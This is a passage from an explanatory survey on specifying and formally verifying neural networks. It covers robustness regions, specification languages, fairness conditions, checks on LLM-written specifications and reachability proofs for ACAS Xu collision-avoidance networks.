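The closest of the ten examples therefore always has the correct label, so comparing x with these examples classifies it perfectly. Conversely, suppose f is a perfect classifier. Let d(x, x′) be 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Then images with the same label are at distance 0 and images with different labels are at distance 1, so d is aligned.

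The lemma still allows correct specifications. Alignment must hold at all distances, however large, while a specification only needs a region in which every image has the same label, and that region may leave out many other images with that label. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. A ball around x with a radius below ε*(x) is a correct region, though a small one. If the distance is misaligned, however, some images with the same true label as x lie further away than ε*(x), and a ball large enough to include them also includes images with a different true label.

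### Whether small radii solve the problem

Keeping ε small avoids this problem for the certificate itself, as far as anyone knows. A change of 2/255 per pixel is hard to see, and nobody has shown that it can turn a photograph of a dog into one of a cat. But there is limited room to increase current radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. The largest CIFAR-10 radius in the competition's certified-training benchmark is 8/255, half the change used in the shower curtain example.

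They also found that MNIST networks trained for radii below 0.1 made more errors on the relabelled images than an undefended network. They took this as evidence that small radii don't avoid the problem, and suggested that aiming for robustness in such balls may be "inherently futile" as a defence against arbitrary attacks. The relabelled images involved changes of 0.3 or 0.4, well outside the small balls, so the errors don't contradict a certificate for radius 0.1, but they show that training a network to earn the certificate can make it worse on images the certificate doesn't cover. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the harm, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

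Small balls also leave out nearly every image a camera will capture. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the l∞ distance between all pairs of MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Balls of that size around the training images should therefore contain none of the test images, and the paper puts their coverage at 0%. A certificate for a ball is evidence about how the network handles noise and tampering on one photograph, but not about how it will handle a new one.

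### Regions based on meaning

Researchers have proposed several regions that follow the content of an image more closely. Each replaces the assumption about balls with a different one.

| Region | Example for the braking system | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | One photo of a cyclist, with each pixel changed by up to 2/255 | Every such image still shows a cyclist |
| Geometric change | The same photo taken with the camera turned by up to 1° | The formula for the turn matches what a real camera would record |
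| Learned changes | Every foggy version of the photo that a trained generator can produce | Real fog looks like the generator's fog |
| Region drawn from data | The smallest box around the recorded cyclists, in some learned coding of images | Future cyclists fall inside the box, and other things don't |
| Activation pattern | Every image that switches the network's neurons on and off as cyclists usually do | The network groups images as people do |

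**Geometric changes** are the furthest developed. When a picture rotates by an angle θ, each new pixel takes its value from a point in the old picture, usually as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, so its brightness is a complicated curve in θ. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) encloses this curve between two straight lines. The program first fits a line just below some sampled points of the curve. The curve might dip under the line between samples, so the program also calculates how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. For example, if the gap is 0.03 in the middle of a slice 0.2° wide and can't change by more than 0.1 per degree, it is at least 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 throughout the slice. If the result is negative for any slice, the program lowers the line by that amount.

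The result is an over-approximation of the rotated pictures, and cutting the range of angles into slices makes it tighter. For rotations of up to 30° either way, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of 100 MNIST digits with 6° slices and 98% with 1° slices. That 98% included every digit the network got right without rotation. Using 1° slices took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for an older method. They also certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, and 18% of images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, for rotations of up to 5°.

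A real camera also moves in three dimensions. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derive exact formulas for how the image of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway, changes when the camera moves or turns. The formulas assume that nothing blocks the view and that the lens distortion is known. The researchers then tested networks from earlier competitions on turns of up to 5° and movements of up to a metre. They certified no images for the traffic-sign networks. For a classifier that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible, they certified 16% of images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°.

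These low figures don't prove that the networks fail so often, because the region contains more than the real camera views and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. Durand and colleagues note that splitting the range of movement would tighten the bounds. Still, nobody had trained the runway classifier for robustness, and an aircraft on approach moves by more than 10 centimetres. Ladner and colleagues list camera shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre in a competition benchmark for indoor robots, which shows how far tools have been from handling ordinary movement.

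**Learned changes** are an option when no formula describes the change, as with fog or snow. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses a generative model, a network that turns a clean image and a short list of numbers into an altered image. The region is every image the generator can produce from that clean image as the numbers vary within a set range. A verifier can then analyse the generator and the classifier as one network. The competition has a benchmark of this kind, but it applies a slant to MNIST digits. A slant has an exact formula, so the benchmark tests the method but gives no evidence about fog or snow.

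Even a good generator leaves a gap. If it takes ten numbers as input, its outputs for one photograph form at most a ten-dimensional surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. A real foggy photograph, with its own sensor noise, will almost never lie exactly on that surface. The proof would have to include some margin around the generator's images, and someone would have to show that real images fall within the margin. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers such generators promising, but still describes the distance between formal specifications and real shifts as a "crucial open challenge". (Other researchers put generated camera images inside a control loop, where the same question arises.)

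A newer variant replaces the generator's numbers with words. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies to models that process pictures and text together. It represents a change, such as different weather, with text prompts and calculates how far the change can go before the prediction switches. This makes regions easy to describe, but the certificate applies to the model's own representation of the words, and somebody still has to check that this representation corresponds to actual weather.

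**Regions drawn from data** are built from many variants of an example instead of a rule for producing them. For a competition benchmark for chatbots, researchers made misspelled and reworded versions of sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They converted each version into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same answer. Most points in such a box don't correspond to any of the sentences used to build it. The box may also include sentences with a different meaning and miss rewordings that nobody thought of. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds flat-sided regions in a similar way from driving images, including versions with altered brightness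 and motion blur.

**Activation patterns** define the region by which of the network's neurons are on or off. A ReLU neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Geng and colleagues recorded which neurons were on for each training image of a given digit. In the pattern for that digit, a neuron had to be on if it was on for at least 99% of those images and off if it was on for at most 1%. The remaining neurons could be either. The region contains every possible image that matches the pattern, however far it is from any training image.

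For the digit 1, the verifier Marabou proved that the network never gives another label in this region. The region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, compared with 0% for balls around training images. The paper's abstract gives 84% as the figure for MNIST, but that figure is only for the digit 1. For the other digits, the corresponding patterns cover 71% to 82% of the test images. A looser pattern matches every training image of a 1 and 99% of the test images of a 1, but it also matches some images of other digits.

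Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The researchers took seven images that they had failed to verify with balls alone and combined the ball with a pattern. At a radius of 0.12 they verified three of the seven, and they ruled out only one wrong category for each.

Activation patterns depend on the network being verified. If the network has learned to treat a certain kind of 7 as a 1, those images may well follow the pattern for 1, and the proof will still succeed. Geng and colleagues show a test image for which the verified pattern indicates a 1 and the official label is 7. They attribute the mismatch to a wrong label, and may be right, but the proof can't establish that. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), calls balls around data points an "extremely overfitted" way to learn a specification and looks for patterns that use as few neurons as possible. Smaller patterns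 cover more images, but the network still determines which ones.

### Images that nobody has collected yet

Outside the benchmarks, getting a useful result can be difficult. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) describe an attempt with a small robot car on a track made of Lego road plates. They took 385 photographs and trained a network to find the centre of the track in an image of 112 by 112 pixels. The specification required the network's answer to move only slightly when each pixel changed slightly.

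Most of the tools Bukhari and colleagues tried rejected the network or returned no verdict. One calculated bounds on the output. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the horizontal position of the track's centre could be between 9 and 107. At 0.01, the range was 1 to 112, the whole width of the image. Adding the requirement to the training made almost no difference to these bounds. The team took the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may simply be loose, and in either case they are useless for steering.

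They concluded that finding regions worth verifying is a problem in itself. For all but the simplest networks, people check small neighbourhoods of images they already have, so there is a "lack of real guarantees for unseen data". Their exception is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Unlike a camera image, the input to these networks is a short list of five quantities, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so an engineer can write the region as a range for each quantity. Some competition benchmarks for controllers, with between two and six inputs, go further and cover every state within fixed limits.

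For images, then, people have to test the region as well as the network. One test is to search deliberately for images in the region that deserve a different label, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and show them to people. Random sampling is a poor substitute because random noise rarely turns one object into another. The other test is to collect new images and count how many fall inside the region. This is easy for balls and activation patterns but harder for a generator, because someone has to work out whether any setting of its inputs would produce the new image. The count also holds only for conditions like those in which the images were taken, so a team that tests its region on a thousand dry-weather images of cyclists can't tell how many images of cyclists in snow it would contain.

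## Writing the required behaviour and checking that it says what was meant

Once a team has settled the input region, somebody has to write ψ, the condition on what follows. A sensible-looking condition can easily miss its purpose. For an automatic braking system, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the requirement as

at all times, if the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ.

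The condition "if the car is moving" exempts a car parked in a tight garage. But it also permits a system that never lets the car move, and it forbids edging into that garage at walking pace. A verifier can't detect either problem because it checks the system only against the formula. People have to find such mistakes, and they can find many of them by using a verifier and some recorded data before testing a real car.

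### The main kinds of condition

Most published conditions for networks follow a few patterns. A network that decides a bank's loan applications can illustrate them because its inputs have plain meanings. Let f(x) be 1 if the network approves applicant x and 0 if it refuses.

An output bound limits the answer for a range of inputs. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example that the bank should refuse a person with no income:

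for every x with income(x) = 0, f(x) = 0.

The bound leaves all other applicants open. Someone with an income of one dollar can get any answer.

Monotonicity means that the output never falls when a chosen input rises:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here x ≤ x′ means that x′ has an income at least as high as x and is otherwise identical. The condition doesn't set the income at which approval should begin, and a network that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it. It also doesn't cover an applicant whose income and mortgage both rise, because it only compares applicants who differ in income alone.

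Checking monotonicity takes two runs of the network, one for each applicant. Christakis and colleagues call a requirement that compares k runs a k-safety property. One of their examples is that if the bank refuses a person whose income then falls, it should still refuse:

if f(x) = 0 and x′ is x with a lower income, then f(x′) = 0.

For a network that only answers yes or no, this is monotonicity in reverse. Other two-run properties don't involve raising or lowering a single input. For example, a network that correctly reads a blurred digit should also correctly read the sharp original, and blurring changes most of the pixels. This property also has a gap, because it allows any answer for the sharp digit if the network misreads the blurred one. Another property needs 20 runs. A network lands a simulated spacecraft ten times from each of two starting positions, and it must succeed at least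 as often from the easier one.

Christakis and colleagues wrote such properties in the NOMOS language and automatically searched eight trained models for violations. They found violations of 33 of the 52 properties, counting a property once for each model it applied to. Because this was testing, it did not prove that the other 19 hold.

Proving a property that compares two runs is harder than proving a bound. Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from earlier, with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 0.5], and suppose the output must not fall when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same. Interval arithmetic puts the output of each run in [0.5, 2], so the second output minus the first lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. That range includes negative values, so it doesn't prove the property. But both runs have the same x₂, so the ReLU(x₂) terms cancel and the difference is x₁′ − x₁, where x₁′ is the raised value of x₁.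 This is never negative. A verifier therefore needs a way to use what the two runs have in common.

### Two meanings of "fair"

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. If the network approves exactly those 90 people, it satisfies a fairness formula that requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, but violates one that requires equal approval rates among all applicants in each group.

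- **Equal true-positive rates** require that, among people who would repay, the network approves the same share of each group. It approves 60 out of 60 in group A and 30 out of 30 in group B. Both rates are 100%, so the condition holds.
- **Equal approval rates**, also called demographic parity, require that the network approves the same share of all applicants in each group. It approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the condition fails.

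To equalise approvals at 45 per group, the bank would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and approve 15 in group B who would not. The true-positive rates would then be 75% and 100%, so the first condition would fail instead. Approving 60 people in each group, including everyone who would repay, satisfies both conditions. But half of the loans to group B would then go bad, compared with none of the loans to group A, and some people would call that unfair too. The bank, its regulator or the law should choose between these outcomes before anyone runs a verifier.

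The equal approval rates formula ignores repayment, so the bank could approve the safest applicants from one group and random applicants from the other and still satisfy the formula. Equal true-positive rates depend on who would repay, which the bank never learns for the people it refuses. Both formulas also concern rates in a population, so a proof about either needs a model of who applies, unlike a proof of a statement about every x.

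A third definition requires the same answer when only the group changes, so it doesn't refer to populations. This is a two-run property. A network that doesn't receive the group as an input satisfies it automatically, even if the applicant's postcode reveals the group. Seshia and colleagues also describe counterfactual fairness, which compares the applicant with a version of the same person who belongs to the other group. Other facts about that person, such as income, might then differ as well, so somebody has to supply and defend a causal model.

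### What specification languages can express

A team can only prove properties that its tools can express. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, assumed one network with one input and one output. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it also could not refer to neurons inside the network, and that it needed special tooling for properties that compare runs. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 input values.

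A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the author has to negate the requirement by hand. Suppose a classifier must score the digit 7 above every other digit on a set of images. The negation is that at least one other digit scores at least as high as 7. An author might mistakenly write nine separate lines, one saying this of each other digit. The format requires all the lines to hold at once, so a counterexample would have to rank 7 last. If a network reads every one of the images as a 1, with 7 in second place, the verifier correctly finds no counterexample of that kind, and the network passes.

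Benchmark designers worked around the limits by moving parts of the specification into the network, and Ladner and colleagues describe several cases among the 2026 benchmarks. One condition compared the output with a formula involving the inputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Another benchmark used a network that plans the flow of electricity in a power grid. Its designers built the check of the physical constraints into the network because VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines. A third benchmark came from a database system in which one network chooses which of several others to run. Its designers trained a single larger network to replace them all, so a proof about the benchmark isn't a proof about the original system.

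*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new version, which removes many of these restrictions. A file can now declare several networks, or several copies of one, and can refer to hidden layers. To state monotonicity, a user declares the network, declares a second copy as "equal-to" the first, and asks for two inputs that break the rule. The label lets the verifier reuse its results for one copy on the other. Users must also state the type of number, and the verifier may treat the arithmetic as exact only if they write "real".

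All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions. Four others, including one on monotonicity, came only in the new version and supplied 200 of the 3,618 problems. A query in the new version still tests only whether some combination of inputs breaks the rule, so it cannot directly express an approval rate across a population.

Two other projects let people write specifications at a higher level and translate them for the verifiers. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes CAISAR, which lets users state a property of several networks and connect it to a data file. One example passes one network's output to another and checks the final answer for every image in a dataset. CAISAR supports nine verification tools and automatically edits the networks to fit what each one accepts, which the benchmark designers did by hand. The other project,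 Vehicle, focuses on the difference between the quantities people care about and the numbers a network receives.

### Metres, pixels and scaled numbers

Engineers usually rescale inputs before a network sees them. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give the example of a car on a straight road that extends 3 metres to each side of the centre line. Its position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, so the controller has to cope with readings between −3.25 and 3.25. Its inputs are the current reading p and the previous reading q, and its output v is a change in sideways velocity. To keep the car on the road, it is enough that

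−1.25 < v + 2p − q < 1.25.

Before the network receives a reading, the program adds 4 and divides by 8. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.09375, and 3.25 becomes 0.90625. If a and b are the scaled versions of p and q, then p = 8a − 4 and q = 8b − 4, and the condition turns into

2.75 < v + 16a − 8b < 5.25.

An engineer who knows cars can check the first formula but would struggle with the second. In an earlier paper, *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) warn that writing such low-level queries by hand is error-prone and that experts in the application can barely understand the result.

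In Vehicle, the user writes the first formula and the scaling rule, and the tool works out the second. A verifier then proves the scaled condition for the trained network, Vehicle links that condition to the one in metres, and a proof assistant shows that any controller meeting the condition in metres keeps the modelled car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translation into verifier queries is correct. However, Vehicle can only prove what its underlying verifier can handle, and it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. It also needs a requirement that somebody can write down, so it doesn't readily apply to most image and language tasks.

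Images have the same problem. Suppose a team wants to prove robustness to brightness changes of ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but applies that number to pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. The radius on the intended scale is then 0.1/255, or about 0.0004. That is a tenth of one brightness step, so the region normally contains no image that a file could store except the original. The proof will probably succeed, but it covers almost nothing. The opposite mistake makes the region enormous, and the verifier is likely to find a counterexample that reveals the error.

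Some errors of scale are harder to notice. Some systems subtract 0.5 from each pixel and divide by 0.25, which multiplies every difference between inputs by four. A radius of 8/255 applied after this step is a radius of 2/255 on the original pixel scale. As Alberti and colleagues note, such steps often run outside the network file, and VNN-LIB has no way to record them.

Scaling can also add inputs that mean nothing. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the specification can require the input to be exactly 0 or 1, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that every such choice increases the computation needed for verification. People usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1 instead. This is an over-approximation, so a proof still covers both valid answers, but the verifier may return a counterexample with an input of 0.97.

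### Checking a specification at a desk

The order of the checks matters, because a mistake in the input region can make all the later ones meaningless.

The first check is whether the region contains any inputs. If one line requires a pixel to be at least 0.6 and another requires it to be at most 0.4, no input qualifies, and every condition is true of every input in the region. An engineer can test for this by asking the verifier to prove something impossible, such as that the output is both above 1 and below 0. The verifier should return a counterexample, and if it reports a proof, the region is empty. The next check is to count how many recorded cases fall inside the region, as with the image regions earlier, after preprocessing them as the deployed system does. For a pixel ball, the engineer can also brighten the original photograph by one step out of 255. If the result lies outside the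 ball, the radius is too small to be useful.

The next step is to look for vacuous proofs, which succeed without showing how the network behaves. The rule about refused applicants has an "if" part, so a network that refuses nobody in the region satisfies it automatically. To rule this out, one can use the verifier to search for an input in the region that makes the "if" part true. A condition can also be true of every number, as when somebody writes "at least 5 or at most 10" but means "and". To catch this, one can leave the network out, let the output take any value, and check whether the condition can ever fail.

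The third check runs the specification on deliberately broken networks. For the loan example, four bad networks are enough to show what each condition misses, provided that both groups include people with no income and people who would repay:

| Broken network | Refuse if no income | Monotone in income | Same answer if only the group changes | Equal approval rates | Equal true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
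| Approves everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Refuses everyone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approves only group A | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approves only low incomes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Depends on who applies | Depends on who applies |

A network that refuses everyone passes all five conditions, so the specification needs at least one more, such as a description of applicants the bank must approve. To test the specification with a real network, a team can deliberately break the network by swapping two outputs, disconnecting an important input or training on shuffled labels. Tiny random changes to the weights are less useful because they may not alter the behaviour enough to matter.

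Fourth, people who know the application should read the counterexamples in the units they normally use, so Vehicle converts the scaled numbers back to those units. A loan officer may see that an applicant of 19 with 30 years of employment can't exist, which means the region is too large. If the applicant could exist, either the officer finds the network's answer reasonable, which means the condition is wrong, or the network has a fault.

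The size of a violation matters as well. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a yes-or-no condition can give opposite verdicts to two almost identical networks, one just inside the limit and one just outside. It proposes a logic in which conditions can hold to different degrees. Reporting how far the output missed the limit gives the reader some of the same information. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to read, so experts should also look at the broken networks that passed.

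Finally, two people can independently turn the same sentence into a formula. A solver can then search for a combination of inputs and outputs that one formula accepts and the other rejects. For conditions on individual runs, this search doesn't require a network. The example of 200 applicants is such a disagreement over "fair", and the two people would have to ask the bank what it meant. The check can't catch an assumption that both people share. For example, two engineers who hadn't thought of the moon would have written the same wrong specification for the radar at Thule.

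### Specifications written by language models

Recent studies have measured how well some of these checks work, mostly on specifications that language models wrote for ordinary programs. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) calls a postcondition, which is the condition on a program's result, too strong if it rejects an intended output and too weak if it accepts an unintended one. Weakness is harder to test for, because there is no limit to the number of wrong outputs.

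A single specification can both accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. *SpecRL* (2026) discusses a program that finds the largest number in a list, with a specification that only requires the result to be at least 0. For the list (3, 8), the specification accepts the wrong answer 5, and for (−3, −8) it rejects the correct answer, −3. *SpecRL* scores a specification by the share of plausible wrong outputs it rejects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a specification as complete if it distinguishes the original program from every faulty version in a generated set, but describes this as a proxy for completeness, since there may be faults that the set doesn't include.

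In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java programs that a verifier had already accepted. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools produced the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had accepted a statement that doesn't restrict the result. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program, so the proof was about different code.

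The researchers then tested the specifications on correct results and on slightly altered ones, such as a number with 1 or 2 added. Only 35.6% both held for most of the correct results and rejected most of the wrong ones. One accepted specification, for a program that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, required a lower-case letter to become some capital letter, so a program that turns "b" into "Q" would pass. It also excluded characters such as "+", which the real program handles correctly.

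Automatic scores of this kind are useful but rough. On a sample of 100 specifications, the score agreed with the joint judgement of two human raters 67 times. An older score, the share of faulty programs that fail verification, has a different weakness, because a verifier's failure to finish a proof counts as a rejection. Misu and colleagues found that even an empty specification scored above zero for this reason. A team that runs broken networks through a verifier should therefore count a rejection only when the verifier produces a real counterexample. When Misu and colleagues gave their own scores to three coding agents as feedback, separately for each clause and each kind of fault, all three wrote good specifications for more of the tasks, judged on tests they hadn't seen.

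*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on writing specifications for 164 short Python problems. A specification passed if it could be proved to accept every correct example (756 per problem on average) and could not be proved to accept any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems (28%) and the worst on 2 (1%).

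These scores are a weaker measure of the models' ability to write specifications than they seem, because Gemini also had to find the proofs. When Yang and colleagues gave it specifications written by human experts, it completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164 problems, so 46 is close to the highest score a model could have achieved on this test. As the researchers stress, a successful proof is good evidence for a specification, but a proof may fail because of either the specification or the prover.

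The two studies seem to disagree about weak specifications. In the second, every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed the check against the wrong ones. The problems were simple, and the models had instructions to describe the full behaviour of the program. The check was also lenient, because a language model first judged whether the specification accepted the wrong example, and if its answer was no, the study required no proof.

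None of these studies covers neural networks, and their percentages don't transfer. Each Java or Python task came with a reference program that could supply the right output for any valid input. A team with an image classifier has right answers only for labelled images, so it can check at far fewer points whether a specification is too weak. Specifications for networks also leave most behaviour open on purpose, so one that accepts many different outputs isn't necessarily faulty.

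The basic problem with verifier acceptance does apply to networks, because a weak statement is usually easier to prove whatever the system is. The problem may be worse for networks, because Vehicle can turn a specification into a training objective, and training a network to satisfy it can exploit whatever the author left out. If the bank relied only on the five conditions in the table, a network that refused everyone would satisfy them all.

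## Modelling the physical system and the passage of time

Suppose a verifier proves that the braking network commands full braking whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 20 metres, it hits the obstacle even though the network met its specification. A sequence of individually sensible outputs can also be dangerous, as when a driver trying to avoid a cyclist keeps switching between left and right. To rule out a crash, the proof has to model the car's motion over time.

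### One step of the closed loop

The network and the car form a closed loop: the network's order changes the car's motion, and the motion changes the network's next input. Many models advance this loop in small steps:

next state = state + (dynamics + control + disturbance) × time step.

The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation, here the gap to the obstacle and the car's speed. The dynamics are the changes that happen regardless of the network's command, such as the gap shrinking because the car is moving. The control is the effect of that command. The disturbance is whatever the modeller can't predict exactly, such as worn brake pads or a slope, and for which the model includes only limits.

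In one example, the gap is 32 metres, the speed is 20 m/s and the time step is 0.1 seconds. The network's braking command is 8 m/s², and the real braking may differ from this by up to 1 m/s².

- After one step the gap is 32 − 20 × 0.1 = 30 metres, and the speed is between 19.1 and 19.3 m/s.
- After two steps the gap is between 28.07 and 28.09 metres, and the speed is between 18.2 and 18.6 m/s.
- In the worst case the car stops after 29 steps, with 2.4 metres left.

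The modelled car never comes within two metres of the obstacle. If the braking could differ from the commanded value by 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the car could hit the obstacle.

This calculation is a simple case of reachability analysis, which tracks a set of states instead of a single one. At each step, a verifier bounds the network's outputs over the current set, and the equation gives an enclosure, a set that contains every possible next state. If the enclosures never touch the unsafe states, the modelled system is safe. If one does, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the enclosure may be too loose. If the enclosure stops changing from one step to the next, later steps add no new states, and the guarantee holds for all future time.

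### What the first ACAS Xu proofs covered

Researchers have tried out these methods mostly on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft, the intruder, and advise a manoeuvre. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers calculate a large table scoring every manoeuvre in every situation, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the best score. The table for the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate an early version of the table. The networks are a research prototype, and the standardised ACAS X uses tables, so a fault in the networks is not evidence of a fault in the fielded system.

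Once a second, one of the 45 networks receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5° per second) and a strong turn left or right (3° per second). In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks with a new verifier. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They found another property to be false, which exposed an input where a network's output differed from the table. A third failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to, but they judged the behaviour acceptable.

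The property about head-on intruders is true, but it doesn't prevent any collisions. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They close at about 1,940 feet per second or faster, so within a second they are less than 500 feet apart, whatever the network advises. If they are also within 100 feet vertically, that counts as a near mid-air collision, which these systems are supposed to prevent. Another of the ten properties covers intruders 250 to 400 feet away, which is already within the 500-foot threshold.

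*Reluplex* did not show that following the advice avoids collisions, and left that to future work. The original ten properties are still a standard test for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list them among the 2026 competition benchmarks, as 186 property-network pairs.

### Adding the aircraft to the proof

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) modelled the motion of both aircraft in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Some ACAS X systems were not public, so they built two of their own, inspired by early versions. VerticalCAS issues instructions to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues instructions to turn.

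Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into cells, about 654,000 for VerticalCAS and 74 million for HorizontalCAS. For each cell, a verifier determined which advisories the network could give. They then assumed that the network could give any of these advisories at any point in the cell, calculated where the aircraft could be one second later, and marked every cell that overlapped that region. They repeated this step until the set of marked cells stopped changing. For both systems, the final set contained no near collisions, so the modelled aircraft always stay safely apart.

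The proofs needed strict assumptions. In VerticalCAS, the intruder flies level. In HorizontalCAS, it flies straight at 185 feet per second, while the other aircraft flies at 200 and turns at exactly the assumed rate. The model used to design HorizontalCAS was less strict and let the intruder turn by up to 1° per second. This was workable because the design model weighted manoeuvres by their probability, whereas reachability analysis counts everything its model allows, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions to see when the proofs would fail.

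| System | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration differs from the assumed range by up to 5 ft/s² | Safe |
| VerticalCAS | Acceleration differs by up to 6 ft/s² | No proof |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot may respond up to 3 seconds late | No proof, until an added rule blocked repeated reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates of both aircraft vary slightly | No proof |
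| HorizontalCAS, retrained to alert earlier | Turn rates vary by up to 0.2° per second | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Position measurements are up to 5% off | No proof |
| HorizontalCAS | Intruder is as fast as the other aircraft | No proof |

A proof may fail only because the cells were too coarse, but the failure with the late pilot has a recognisable cause. Suppose the intruder is slightly higher and the system advises a descent while the pilot is still following an older instruction to climb. The aircraft rises past the intruder and the system now advises a climb, but the pilot is following the earlier advice to descend. Each advisory is reasonable when the network gives it, so checking a property of single answers would not reveal the problem.

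Three years later, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the 45 original networks over the full range of speeds they were meant to handle, up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft. Its other assumptions favoured the networks: the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

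Bak and Tran worked backwards from all the near collisions. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the necessary advisory. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were out of range of each other. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks.

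The method found near collisions in less than a minute, and they still happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system steered it back in. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. The two values describe the same direction, but the network's input jumps, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

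Generous assumptions strengthen this result. A counterexample only has to be something that can happen, and some intruders do fly straight. A safety proof based on the same assumptions would be weak because it would not cover intruders that turn.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner cruises, but only with rounded inputs. They found another near collision without rounding at 964 feet per second, just below that range. When they fixed the speeds at the 200 and 185 feet per second that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, the system with rounded inputs was safe. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and the choice of speeds seems to explain much of the difference in their results.

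Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the same number of encounters usually produced none.

Another approach is to make the network agree with the table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) store the inputs for which a network gives the wrong advisory in a small extra table, which the system checks first. With this addition, open-source systems based on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS match the full table at every point of its grid. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions instead of points, so it also covered the inputs in between. In both versions, the system's safety still depends on whether the full table is safe.

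### What happens between the checks

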